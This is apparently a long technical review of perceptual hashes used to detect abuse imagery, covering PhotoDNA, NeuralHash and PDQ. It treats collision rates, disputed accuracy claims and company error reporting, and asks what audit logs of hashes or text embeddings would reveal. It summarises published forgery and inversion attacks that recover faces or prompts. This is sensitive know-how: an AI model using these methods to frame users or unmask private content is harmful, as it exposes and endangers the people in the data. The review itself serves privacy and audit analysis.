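But the claim to have found the first natural collisions in NeuralHash is wrong. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two in ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, within weeks of Apple's announcement. If that search covered a million images, it found two collisions in about half a trillion pairs. The celebrity set produced 12 in about 20 billion pairs, a rate roughly 150 times as high, so the collision rate depends heavily on which pictures are compared.

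### Why a long hash can behave like a short one

In an ideal hash of *n* bits, each bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Two unrelated images would then share a hash once in 2ⁿ comparisons. The first collision in a collection would take fewer than 2ⁿ images, because each new image can collide with any earlier one. An ideal 96-bit hash would be expected to produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images, whereas NeuralHash, which is also 96 bits, produced one after about 70,000 faces.

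One reason is that many of its bits are lopsided when the picture is a face. Among photographs without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. Among faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that two images agree on it is

*p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)²

which is 0.5 for a fair bit but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of images. A lopsided bit does less to tell two pictures apart. Multiplying these chances over all 96 bits gives the probability of a collision, provided the bits are independent. On that assumption the first collision among faces would still have taken about 12 trillion images.

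The bits are not independent, though, so they distinguish images less well than the same number of independent bits would. Among faces, 14% of the possible pairs of NeuralHash bits agreed noticeably more or less often than independent bits should, compared with only 0.2% among photographs without people.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sum up these defects in one number, the length of an ideal hash that would have the same collision rate. This is the function's number of effective bits, *n*′, and for rare collisions it is very nearly

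*n*′ = log₂(pairs compared / false matches)

Without near-duplicates, the celebrity set has 197,970 images, which make 19.6 billion pairs. At the stricter setting, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one of those pairs, which gives about 34.2 effective bits (log₂ of the number of pairs per false match). At the looser setting, it wrongly matched 32 pairs, or one in about 610 million, which gives 29.2 effective bits. NeuralHash has just under 31 effective bits.

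PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash distinguishes faces about as well as an ideal 34-bit hash. Some of this loss is deliberate. PhotoDNA accepts near matches so that it can recognise altered copies, so each entry on a hash list also covers many nearby hashes. Loosening the threshold makes each entry cover more hashes and reduces the effective length by five bits.

### One in 20 billion or one in 2,000?

A false-match rate of one in 20 billion sounds negligible, but it is a rate per comparison, and a matcher compares each upload with every entry on the list. If the list has *L* entries, the chance that an innocent image matches at least one of them is

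1 − (1 − 2^(−*n*′))^*L* ≈ *L* / 2^(*n*′)

With 34.2 effective bits and a list of 10 million, about one innocent image in 2,000 would match something on the list. This rate of 0.05% is 10 million divided by about 20 billion. It would fall to 0.005% with a list of 1 million and rise to about 0.5% with a list of 100 million. At the looser setting, the rate for a list of 10 million is 1.6%.

The study presents these percentages slightly differently, as the share of images that would collide if someone hashed 1, 10 or 100 million images and compared them all with one another. A platform compares uploads only with its list, so its error rate per image depends on the length of the list, not on the number of uploads. A service that checked 100 million photos against a list of 1 million would expect about 5,000 false matches. Using the study's figure for 100 million images would give about 510,000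 instead.

The estimate for the stricter setting also depends on a single collision. A standard 95% interval around one event runs from about one collision in 3.5 billion comparisons to one in 770 billion. At those rates, between 0.3% and 0.001% of images would collide with an entry on a list of 10 million.

It is also unclear how well celebrity portraits represent real uploads and real CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose faces because CSAM often contains them and because they are common on phones. They acknowledge that the collection is narrow, since most of the images show celebrities facing the camera and more than 70% show white people. They asked organisations with access to CSAM for help, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. The calculation also assumes that an innocent upload resembles the listed images as much as one celebrity portrait resembles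 another, which is a poor assumption for a photo of a receipt or a beach.

Microsoft's figures suggest that the real rate is much lower. The European Commission reports that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 of them as CSAM. A false-match rate of 0.05% would have produced nearly 5 million false matches. The published figure may leave out matches that human reviewers rejected, but it is hard to believe that they rejected almost 200 for each one they kept. More likely, ordinary uploads match falsely far less often than portraits do, or Microsoft uses a shorter list or a stricter threshold.

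### Where "1 in 50 billion" came from

The best-known claim about PhotoDNA's accuracy, that it errs once in 50 billion, began as a target. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who worked on PhotoDNA, agreed that such a technology would have to take less than two milliseconds per image, classify abuse images correctly at least 99% of the time, and wrongly classify an image as abuse no more than once in 50 billion.

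By 2019, PhotoDNA's target error rate was being used to describe its performance. *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), testimony to a U.S. House committee, gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but did not describe a test or give the unit. The European Commission cites this testimony for its statement that the rate is no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing". It made this claim in 2023 and repeated it in November 2025.

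The host of SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) listed the original requirements and called them "set up to fail". Farid agreed that any one of them would have been impossible to meet "with the technology then, and even today". Farid added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so Farid may not have been judging PhotoDNA.

The claim could be roughly right or far off, depending on its unit. If it means one error in 50 billion comparisons, the celebrity test should have produced about 0.4 false matches. At the stricter setting it produced one. The chance of at least one was about one in three, so that result is not evidence against the claim. The looser setting produced 32, about 80 times the expected number, so the claim fails there, at least for faces.

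If the target means one error in 50 billion images, even the stricter setting's estimated error rate of 0.05% against a list of 10 million is about 25 million times too high. A function would need about 59 effective bits to reach the target with a list of that length.

The wording of the 2008 requirement and Farid's testimony both suggest a rate per image. In the testimony, he compared the figure with a Facebook system that misjudged about one image in ten when distinguishing broccoli from marijuana. But a rate per image would have been hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in 50 billion, a tester needs about 150 billion trials without an error. That is five months of Facebook uploads at the billion a day Farid cited. A rate per comparison would be much easier to test, because comparing 550,000 images with one another provides enough pairs, so if there was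 a test, it probably counted comparisons.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions miss the target by many orders of magnitude. That conclusion is right if the target is a rate per image and portraits are a fair model of uploads. They don't consider the other reading of the target, under which their result for the stricter setting is compatible with the claim.

In 2021 Apple published its best-known figure in yet another unit, the chance of wrongly flagging a given account in a year, which it put at less than one in a trillion. That estimate covered the whole planned system, which would have flagged an account only after a minimum number of matches, so 12 collisions in NeuralHash do not refute it. Requiring several matches is a strong safeguard if false matches occur independently, but a weaker one for someone who keeps 50 nearly identical selfies, because if one matches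 falsely, the others may too.

The researchers told both companies about their results before publishing. Apple reproduced all of them, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. The researchers describe "constructive discussions" with Microsoft and say their results are accurate for the version of PhotoDNA now in use, but they do not say that Microsoft reproduced them.

### Errors that survive the safeguards

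Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft all reported to the European Commission that trained people check images flagged by hash matching. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft also have analysts check the quality of the hashes on their lists. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes daily human audits of a sample of matches, an alert when one group of matches grows unusually large, and an appeal process for users.

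EU rules require these companies to publish error rates for detecting abuse in private messages. The companies calculated their 2024 rates in different ways.

| Company | Errors counted | Divided by | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | 1,834 flagged items | 0.54% |
| Meta | about 1,800 items restored after appeals | 1.5 million items it acted on | 0.12% |
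| LinkedIn | 0 account restrictions reversed | 0 appeals | 0% |
| Microsoft | none given | none given | none |

LinkedIn's perfect score comes from dividing zero by zero, which has no defined value. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, although it had reversed its initial decisions on 34 items.

Meta's 0.12% is more informative, but it probably underestimates how many flags were wrong. Meta restored items only after users appealed, and they appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, or 5%. Some innocent users presumably gave up or never tried. Meta reversed 2.3% of the appealed decisions, but the error rate among the rest is probably lower, since people who knew they had shared abuse images had little reason to appeal. Google's method is better because it does not depend on complaints, but ten errors are too few for a precise rate. Either company's errors may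 also include images that matched the hash list but should not have been on it.

Neither figure shows how often the matcher wrongly flags innocent pictures. Suppose a service scans a billion innocent pictures and a million copies of listed ones. If its matcher wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million and catches 80% of the copies, it makes 1,000 false matches and 800,000 correct ones, so about 0.12% of its flags are wrong. If there were only a thousand copies to find, the same matcher would make 1,000 false matches and 800 correct ones. More than half of its flags would then be wrong, even though its error rate on innocent pictures would be the same.

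Meta's rate is the share of its decisions that it reversed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe it as in line with their own estimates for PhotoDNA, but they estimated the share of all images that would match wrongly, so the two numbers could be equal only by coincidence.

### What can an auditor do with the hashes alone?

If a log holds the hash of each upload, the matching list entry and the threshold, an auditor can recompute the distance between the hashes and confirm that the provider followed its own rule. The auditor also needs to know which version of the hash function the provider used. Apple replaced the NeuralHash files on its computers around the end of 2023 without announcing it, and an auditor who used the old version could get different results. A correct recomputation doesn't show that the two pictures look alike, because a false match passes the same check.

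The distance between two hashes gives some indication of which matches to doubt. In the celebrity test, PhotoDNA's stricter setting produced 3,506 correct matches and one false one. Loosening it added 294 correct matches and 31 false ones, so nearly one in ten of the added matches was wrong, compared with about one in 3,500 at the stricter setting. The proportions would be different on a real platform, which has its own mix of copies and innocent pictures. But an auditor could still ask people who may lawfully view the images to check the matches nearest the threshold first.

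An auditor can also set an upper limit on the false-match rate without seeing any pictures, if the log includes every match, even those that reviewers later rejected. If a provider scanned 100 million images and recorded 2,000 matches, at most 2,000 were false, or 0.002% of the images. The 0.05% rate estimated from celebrity faces would have produced about 50,000 false matches, so the auditor could rule it out for that service. This check requires the provider to disclose how many images it scanned. Of the four companies in the table, only Microsoft and LinkedIn gave the Commission that figure.

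Missed matches have no similar ceiling. The hash of a missed copy is too far from the relevant list entry to match, and the auditor cannot distinguish it from the hash of an innocent photo. To estimate how many copies a matcher misses, an auditor would have to test it on pairs of lawful images, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did, and assume that the results also apply to CSAM. If PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of copies on a real platform, a log with 759 correct matches would mean that users had uploaded about 1,000 copies and PhotoDNA had missed about 241 of them.

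## Can an image hash be forged, or turned back into a picture?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 20 billion pairs of portraits to find one false match in PhotoDNA at its stricter setting. But an attacker can create false matches, or collisions, deliberately. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) did so in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, with success rates close or equal to 100%.

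The researchers first wrote their own mathematical description of PhotoDNA's secret algorithm. This version, which they call Alleged PhotoDNA, produced the same hashes as the original on a large set of test images. They then tested their attacks on both. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced hashes that were only close to the target, but the new ones can match it exactly. According to the news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The researchers also found that small alterations to a listed image can make a matcher miss it.

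### What a forged match does to the evidence

Cryptographers distinguish forgeries by how much the forger gets to choose. In a collision, the forger makes two pictures with the same hash and can choose both. In a second preimage, the forger starts with an existing picture and has to make a different one with the same hash. Deryck and colleagues did both with PhotoDNA, but nobody knows how to do either with SHA-256.

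Suppose a log records the PhotoDNA hash of each upload and the list entry it matched. Someone sends a colleague a doctored beach photo whose hash is close to that of a listed abuse image, and the colleague's phone backs it up. The matcher flags the photo, and the log entry looks the same as it would for a real abuse image. Deryck and colleagues say it is easy to incriminate someone this way. However, the sender needs the hash of a listed image, which platforms do not publish. In client-side scanning, each user's device checks images before encrypting them. If every device stored a copy of the list, the hashes would be harder to keep secret.

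Forgery can also help the guilty. A user who uploaded an abuse image could make a harmless picture with the same hash and claim to have uploaded that instead.

The provider has the most opportunity to cheat because it writes the log. It can copy a hash from the list into an entry without making a picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on ways to verify images and video, warns that tampered software on a user's device could also send a false hash to the database. A forged picture helps the provider when the auditor asks for the file behind an entry. A provider that ignored a genuine match could hand over a harmless picture forged to have the recorded hash, and claim that it had rightly overruled a false match.

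A cryptographic hash in the same entry would prevent that substitution, because the provider could not find a second file with the same hash. It would not help if the provider had recorded the wrong file from the start. C2PA is a technical standard for recording where a media file came from. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that C2PA uses a cryptographic hash to tie a record to an exact file and allows a perceptual hash only for finding the record again. An audit log also needs both, the perceptual hash to show why the matcher flagged an upload and the cryptographic hash to establish exactly which file it was.

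Human review is the usual answer to forged matches. A reviewer who opens the doctored beach photo sees a beach and rejects the match. This is a good safeguard, and the large companies that reported to the European Commission say they use it. It would limit the harm to a delay for the user and wasted work for the reviewer, although an attacker could send enough forgeries to make that work a problem.

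But the safeguard works only if someone looks at the original, and an auditor usually cannot. Without the file, the auditor has only a note that a reviewer confirmed the match, and the provider wrote that note too.

Recomputing the distance between the two hashes does not reveal a forgery either. An exact forgery has a distance of zero, so an auditor who checks the most distant matches first, which is sensible when errors are accidental, would reach it last.

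### Are other hashes as easy to forge?

Kazempourradi and colleagues altered unrelated product photographs to try to make them match chosen images in a registry of nearly 100,000. Neural networks trained to recognise copies were the easiest systems to fool. With small changes to the pixels, they forged matches for 87% of the photographs on one network and 60% on another. With somewhat larger changes, the rates rose to 100% and 97%. Against PDQ, they succeeded only 6% of the time, even with changes large enough to spoil the picture.

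They explain the difference by saying that a network that recognises altered copies has to change its output gradually as the pixels change, which also makes the output easier to steer. That makes sense, but the 6% is one attack's result on 100 images, not a limit on what a better attack could do. PhotoDNA, which is not a neural network either, also looked much harder to forge until researchers worked out its mathematics.

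Some researchers think the danger has been exaggerated. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tried to forge matches for 100 photographs against PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and every attempt failed. A year earlier, Prokos and colleagues had reported success rates of 83% against PhotoDNA and 100% against PDQ.

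The two teams set different rules. Madden and colleagues limited each attack to a few thousand queries, capped the damage to the picture, and required the forged hash to be very close to the target. The earlier attacks used between 600,000 and 2 million queries, and a much looser resemblance counted as success. Both results can therefore be right, but the stricter definition is a fairer test of the hash functions, since a forged hash too far from the target would not match in practice.

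Madden and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could submit pictures and see their hashes but did not know how the hash function worked. They argued that this was realistic because companies keep their functions secret. It was a strange assumption for PDQ, which Meta had published in 2019. It was already doubtful for PhotoDNA, because a copy of the software leaked in 2021, and it no longer holds now that the 2026 description is available. A limit on queries also does little to stop someone who can compute hashes on a laptop. An auditor should therefore assume that a determined person can forge a PhotoDNA match, though the evidence on forging PDQ matches is mixed.

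### From a hash back to a face

A log of perceptual hashes would be safe to hand over if nobody could learn anything about the pictures from it. The website for NCMEC's Take It Down service said that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. The service lets people report sexual images taken of them when they were under 18, by sending a hash computed on their own device. It received about 89,000 hashes in 2023.

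Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They trained AI models on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, then gave the models hashes of portraits outside that set. They tested PDQ, which Take It Down uses, as well as PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple function much like the one in Ofcom's hamburger example. The models produced pictures that showed the person's hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. The work needed only a graphics card released in 2015. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and received no reply.

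The measurements are less striking than the example pictures. Hawkes and colleagues hashed each reconstruction and its original, then measured how much of the two hashes matched. The table gives the averages.

| Hash the picture was rebuilt from | Agreement under aHash | Under PDQ | Under NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
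| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

Two unrelated photographs agree on about half of their PDQ bits, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the image's features were correctly recovered, as the researchers write. Two portraits may well agree on more, because both have a face in the middle. The study gives no score for a randomly chosen celebrity, so it is hard to say how much of the 54.8% for PDQ came from the hash. The 96.4% for aHash is partly circular, since it mostly shows that the rebuilt picture fits the hash the model built it from.

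PhotoDNA's scores are harder to dismiss. They are the highest in two columns and second only to that circular result in the third.

Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tried to invert hashes of handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied collection of photographs. They failed with the varied photographs and had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes. They report that the rebuilt faces could not be used to recognise anyone. Digits follow a common pattern, as do portraits, so a model can produce something plausible by starting from that pattern and adjusting it.

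An earlier version of *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, written by Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues in June 2024, said that all three hashes leaked significant information and allowed reliable reconstruction, given enough context. The revised version says that hashes protect privacy sufficiently. In both versions, the main condition for reconstruction is that the attacker knows what kind of picture to expect. A log that lists a category beside each hash, such as "non-consensual intimate imagery", can supply some of that context.

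Deryck and colleagues have since recovered the rough shapes of images from PhotoDNA hashes. They used the same mathematical techniques that produce collisions, so the shapes are evidence of what the hash itself contains. A model trained on faces may instead add details it learned from other faces. The result contradicts Microsoft's claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible, but not Madden and colleagues' finding about recognition, because rough shapes show too little detail to identify a face.

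Kazempourradi and colleagues rebuilt small thumbnails of 5,000 images from the images' hashes or descriptors (the longer lists of numbers that neural networks produce), then used each thumbnail to search for its original among the 5,000. The search found the right image for 0.2% of thumbnails rebuilt from PDQ hashes and for between 0.9% and 1.9% of those rebuilt from descriptors. These rates are well above the 0.02% expected from guessing, but the search still failed at least 98% of the time. The pictures were of products, so the test does not directly measure the risk to a person in a photograph.

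Someone who already has a picture can check whether it is in a log by hashing it and searching for the hash, without inverting any hashes. Someone who can guess a prompt can search a refusal log the same way. An abusive former partner with a copy of an intimate image could use a leaked log to learn whether the victim had reported it. If the log uses perceptual hashes, even a resized or re-saved copy would work.

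Hawkes and colleagues conclude that organisations should treat perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves. They recommend private set intersection, which compares two lists without disclosing the entries that do not match. For an audit, that level of care seems right for PhotoDNA and somewhat cautious for PDQ. A complete log would contain a hash of every upload the matcher examined, and nearly all of those uploads would be innocent private pictures.

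### Longer hashes collide less and reveal more

An ideal *n*-bit hash matches only about one in 2ⁿ pictures. A longer hash therefore produces fewer accidental matches, but it also reveals more about the picture because it rules out more alternatives.

Even a long perceptual hash holds far less data than an image. A black-and-white thumbnail 64 pixels square, with 256 shades of grey, takes 32,768 bits. PDQ's 256 bits are 1/128 of that, and PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits are about 1/28. No method can recover the whole thumbnail from so little data, so a model has to fill in the rest using patterns learned from similar pictures. But about 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, so either hash is easily long enough to identify someone in principle, if its bits happened to describe the right features.

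Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off by comparing a neural network's full 12,288-bit descriptor with a version shortened to 256 bits and with PDQ.

| Fingerprint | Length | Altered copies found | Originals identified from the rebuilt thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptor | 12,288 bits | 61.2% | 1.7% |
| Shortened descriptor | 256 bits | 51.9% | 0.8% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 49.5% | 0.2% |

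All three detection rates are based on a limit of one false match in ten million comparisons. Shortening the descriptor halved the leak but lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. Very short hashes can also produce too many false matches. At a limit of one in 100 million comparisons, two of the study's 64-bit hashes were unusable, because even counting only identical hashes as matches would have exceeded the limit.

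How much a hash reveals depends on more than its length. PDQ and the shortened descriptor are equally long and found nearly the same share of copies, yet PDQ revealed about a quarter as much in this test. PhotoDNA does badly at both concealing pictures and telling them apart. Its hash has room for 1,152 bits of information about a picture, but only about 34 effective bits for telling celebrity faces apart. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests longer hashes as a possible defence against manipulated matches, though they would need more computing and storage. PhotoDNA gives reason to doubt this defence, since its hash is by far the longest of the three in common use and researchers can forge it almost every time.

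A secret key can reduce what a hash reveals without shortening the hash. The shortened descriptor in the table depends on a key, and the 0.8% is for an attacker who knows it. An attacker with the wrong key recovered only a blurred average of all the images and identified none of them. This would protect a log that leaked without its key. But an auditor would need the key to hash a complainant's photo and look for it in the log, and could then invert the other entries.

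Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of a hash's bits at random before storing it. Flipping one bit in ten made the rebuilt faces look quite different from the originals. But an auditor who recomputed the hash from the original picture would then get a different hash, and would have to decide whether the difference was deliberate noise or a false entry.

### What does a certified hash guarantee?

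A hash that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a perceptual hash with mathematical proofs. They trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ, penalising it whenever small changes to a picture could move its hash too far or bring it too close to the hash of a different picture.

The proofs follow a range of inputs through the network instead of a single picture. In Yang and colleagues' toy example, the input is a number between −1 and 2. The first layer doubles it, giving a range from −2 to 4, then replaces negative values with zero, leaving 0 to 4. The next two layers multiply by 3 and by 4, so the output must lie between 0 and 48. If every hash in the calculated range still matches the original, no change within the limits can break the match. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so a failed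 proof does not show that an attack exists.

The strongest version achieved this for every test photograph. The guarantee covers any change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel, in pictures only 64 pixels square. It does not cover cropping or rotation, which can change many pixels by far more.

The guarantee against collisions is much narrower. Certifying a large network would have taken too much computation, so Yang and colleagues certified only a small one that hashes handwritten digits. It achieved a certified no-collision rate of 95.4%, within a limited range of pixel values around each digit. They proved that no picture in that range matches two different test digits at once. This doesn't rule out forgery, because a forged picture has to match only its target, not also the harmless picture the forger started from.

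For photographs, the evidence on forgery therefore comes from tests. The researchers altered celebrity portraits to try to match the hashes of 6,000 explicit images. No attempt succeeded when the changes were limited to 8 brightness levels, but 21% succeeded with changes four times as large.

This protection barely reduces accuracy, by the researchers' own measure. They scored each hash on how well it separates altered copies from unrelated pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lightly protected CertPHash averaged 0.98 on everyday photographs, against 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. On a mixture of explicit images and portraits, moving from the weakest protection to the strongest lowered the score only from 0.914 to 0.911. Training with the protection took about five times as long as ordinary training for photographs and nearly twelve times as long for digits,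 but computing a hash afterwards takes no extra time.

That score is weak evidence of how the hash would perform against a long list, where an error rate too low to affect the score could still produce many false matches.

An outside test suggests that CertPHash's main drawback may be that it is worse at telling different images apart. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how much information each bit carries in the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ. PDQ itself scored 1.00, the maximum, which requires each bit to be 0 and 1 equally often. Two variants of CertPHash had less balanced bits and scored 0.50 and 0.43, so their 256 bits carry at most 128 and 110 bits of information. The researchers warn that this may cause more collisions at scale, and they also found only limited gains in robustness. However, they were promoting a rival method and tested only 1,000 images. Yang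 and colleagues' results for photographs come from a version that imitates PhotoDNA, and that version may behave differently.

A newer defence, DualShield, strengthens existing neural-network hashes without retraining them. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that a match survives any sufficiently small change to the upload. They checked that unrelated pictures did not start matching by accident, but they did not test deliberate forgeries or prove anything about them.

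DualShield would also be awkward to use for CSAM. It makes an imperceptible change to each reference image before publication, which is impossible for abuse images already in circulation. It then compares many slightly noisy copies of the upload with noisy copies of the reference image, but a platform that holds only a hash list has no reference image to copy. American law does not let NCMEC supply one.

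## How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding?

Embeddings would let an auditor group the requests in a refusal log by subject, which cryptographic hashes cannot do. But researchers have repeatedly recovered texts from their embeddings, sometimes word for word, so a log of embeddings may still reveal much of the text the provider meant to leave out.

### From a sentence to a vector

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. A neural network adjusts each list based on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The model then combines the lists into a single list, or vector, often by averaging them.

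In a toy model with three numbers per token, "paracetamol" and "overdose" might end up as (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). Their average, (2, 2, 1), is the embedding of "paracetamol overdose". Suppose that "too much paracetamol" comes out as (2, 1, 2) and "mortgage rates" as (1, −2, 2). To get the cosine similarity of the two paracetamol phrases, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Both vectors have length √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3, so

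cos *θ* = (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

For "paracetamol overdose" and "mortgage rates", the products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) uses cosine similarity because it ignores the length of the vectors, which helps when texts differ in length. For example, doubling (2, 2, 1) to (4, 4, 2) does not change any of the cosines above. Real embeddings usually have between several hundred and a few thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning.

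Suppose a generator refuses a nurse's question about overdoses. An auditor with a log of embeddings could find the 50 most similar requests and check which ones the generator answered. If it answered 48 of them, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the other two. A user who complains could also supply the original prompt, which the auditor could embed to find similar requests, even if nobody else had used the same words.

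### Why a vector gives away its text

Anyone else who has the log and can run the embedding model can do that search too. They need only a rough guess at a prompt, whereas with a log of hashes they would have to guess it exactly, down to the punctuation. For example, someone who wants to know whether a certain user asked about abortion can embed a few questions on the subject and check whether any of that user's logged embeddings are close to them. This reveals the topic without reconstructing the text.

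Inversion goes further by improving the guess. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) explains why this can work. An attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 32 tokens. But most of these are gibberish, and after a few words of ordinary language only a small number of continuations are likely. The attacker can also check whether a guess is getting closer by comparing its embedding with the stored vector. In the toy model, "mortgage rates" scores 0 against the vector for "paracetamol overdose", while "too much paracetamol" scores 0.89. With a hash, the attacker can't distinguish a nearly correct guess from any other wrong one.

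An embedding has ample room for a short text, whereas a perceptual hash is too small to hold even a thumbnail of an image. A text of 32 tokens needs at most about 500 bits. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, which take up 49,152 bits at the usual 32 bits each, almost a hundred times what the text needs. Only experiments can show whether the embedding actually contains the exact wording.

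### Exact recovery of short texts

In the best-known experiment, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, 2023) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, embed the guess, and correct it using the difference between the two embeddings. In their strongest setting, the model exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts. That is about two dozen English words, longer than many prompts. They also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

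The result surprised other researchers, partly because an earlier method had scored much worse. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They got similar results and attributed the small differences to missing files. They also tried passwords leaked in 2015, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture, and recovered some of the difficult ones exactly.

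The 92% figure is probably too high for a log of prompts. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested the same method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a one-line question. They trained it on web passages and then tried it on other kinds of text, with 800 examples of each. The table shows the share it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

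| Kind of text | GTR-base, an older open model | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same general instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Of these, the instructions are the closest to what users type into a generator. Nearly half of the health-related ones were recovered word for word from OpenAI's embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped, though they did not test this. These health-related examples, which the researchers chose by keyword, were not patients' records.

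Recovery rates could be higher than these figures, because the researchers allowed only a few rounds of correction and trained each model once. The figures also don't fairly rank the three embedding models, since another method might do better on a different one. The researchers didn't test how well the method would do without the real vector. That would be a serious gap if they had measured only general resemblance, but a model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of a whole question by luck.

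Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organisation that keeps only embeddings, perhaps to comply with rules on storing less data, may be keeping recoverable text without realising it. Kamimura's draft format for refusal logs forbids the provider from storing prompts. A provider that added an embedding to each entry could comply with the wording of that rule and still make perhaps a quarter of its short prompts recoverable.

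### Methods that need less data or access

Morris and colleagues' method needs about 5 million texts with their embeddings for training, and a separate inversion model for each embedding model. Later methods relax some of these requirements. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) trains a text generator on public data, then uses a small number of leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to translate the target's vectors into a form the generator can use. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no leaked pairs and no new model for each embedding model. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also needs no leaked pairs, and learns the translation afresh for each text. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) starts with every token blank and fills them in over several passes.

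| Method | What the attacker needs besides the stored vector | Texts tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs | Short web passages | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Use of the embedding model | 32 tokens, from web passages and office emails | Word overlap of 50 to 60 on web passages |
| Kim and colleagues | Use of the embedding model, about 2,180 times per text | Up to 32 tokens, from web passages and medical papers | ROUGE-L of 17 to 26 |
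| Xiao | 2 million pairs for training, but no use of the embedding model afterwards | 32 tokens, from web pages in many languages | 76% to 81% of tokens correct |

None of these methods comes close to 92% exact recovery. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "A fast brown fox leaps over a sleepy dog" have nine words each and share "brown", "fox", "over" and "dog" in that order, so the score is 4/9, or 44. A score in the forties can therefore mean that the attacker has recovered the meaning of a sentence but fewer than half of its words.

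Chen and colleagues' claim that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack is too strong. The attack scored about 10 with one pair, but random vectors scored 7. A translation fitted to one pair turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the results barely distinguish one text from another. Consistent with this, two quite different embedding models both scored exactly 9.27 with one pair. The attack becomes much more convincing with hundreds of pairs.

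Even then, the pairs have to resemble the target. When Kim and colleagues gave the same method 1,000 pairs from general web text and tested it on other collections, it scored 14 to 16. Their own method did better on the same test, but its best score was only 26.

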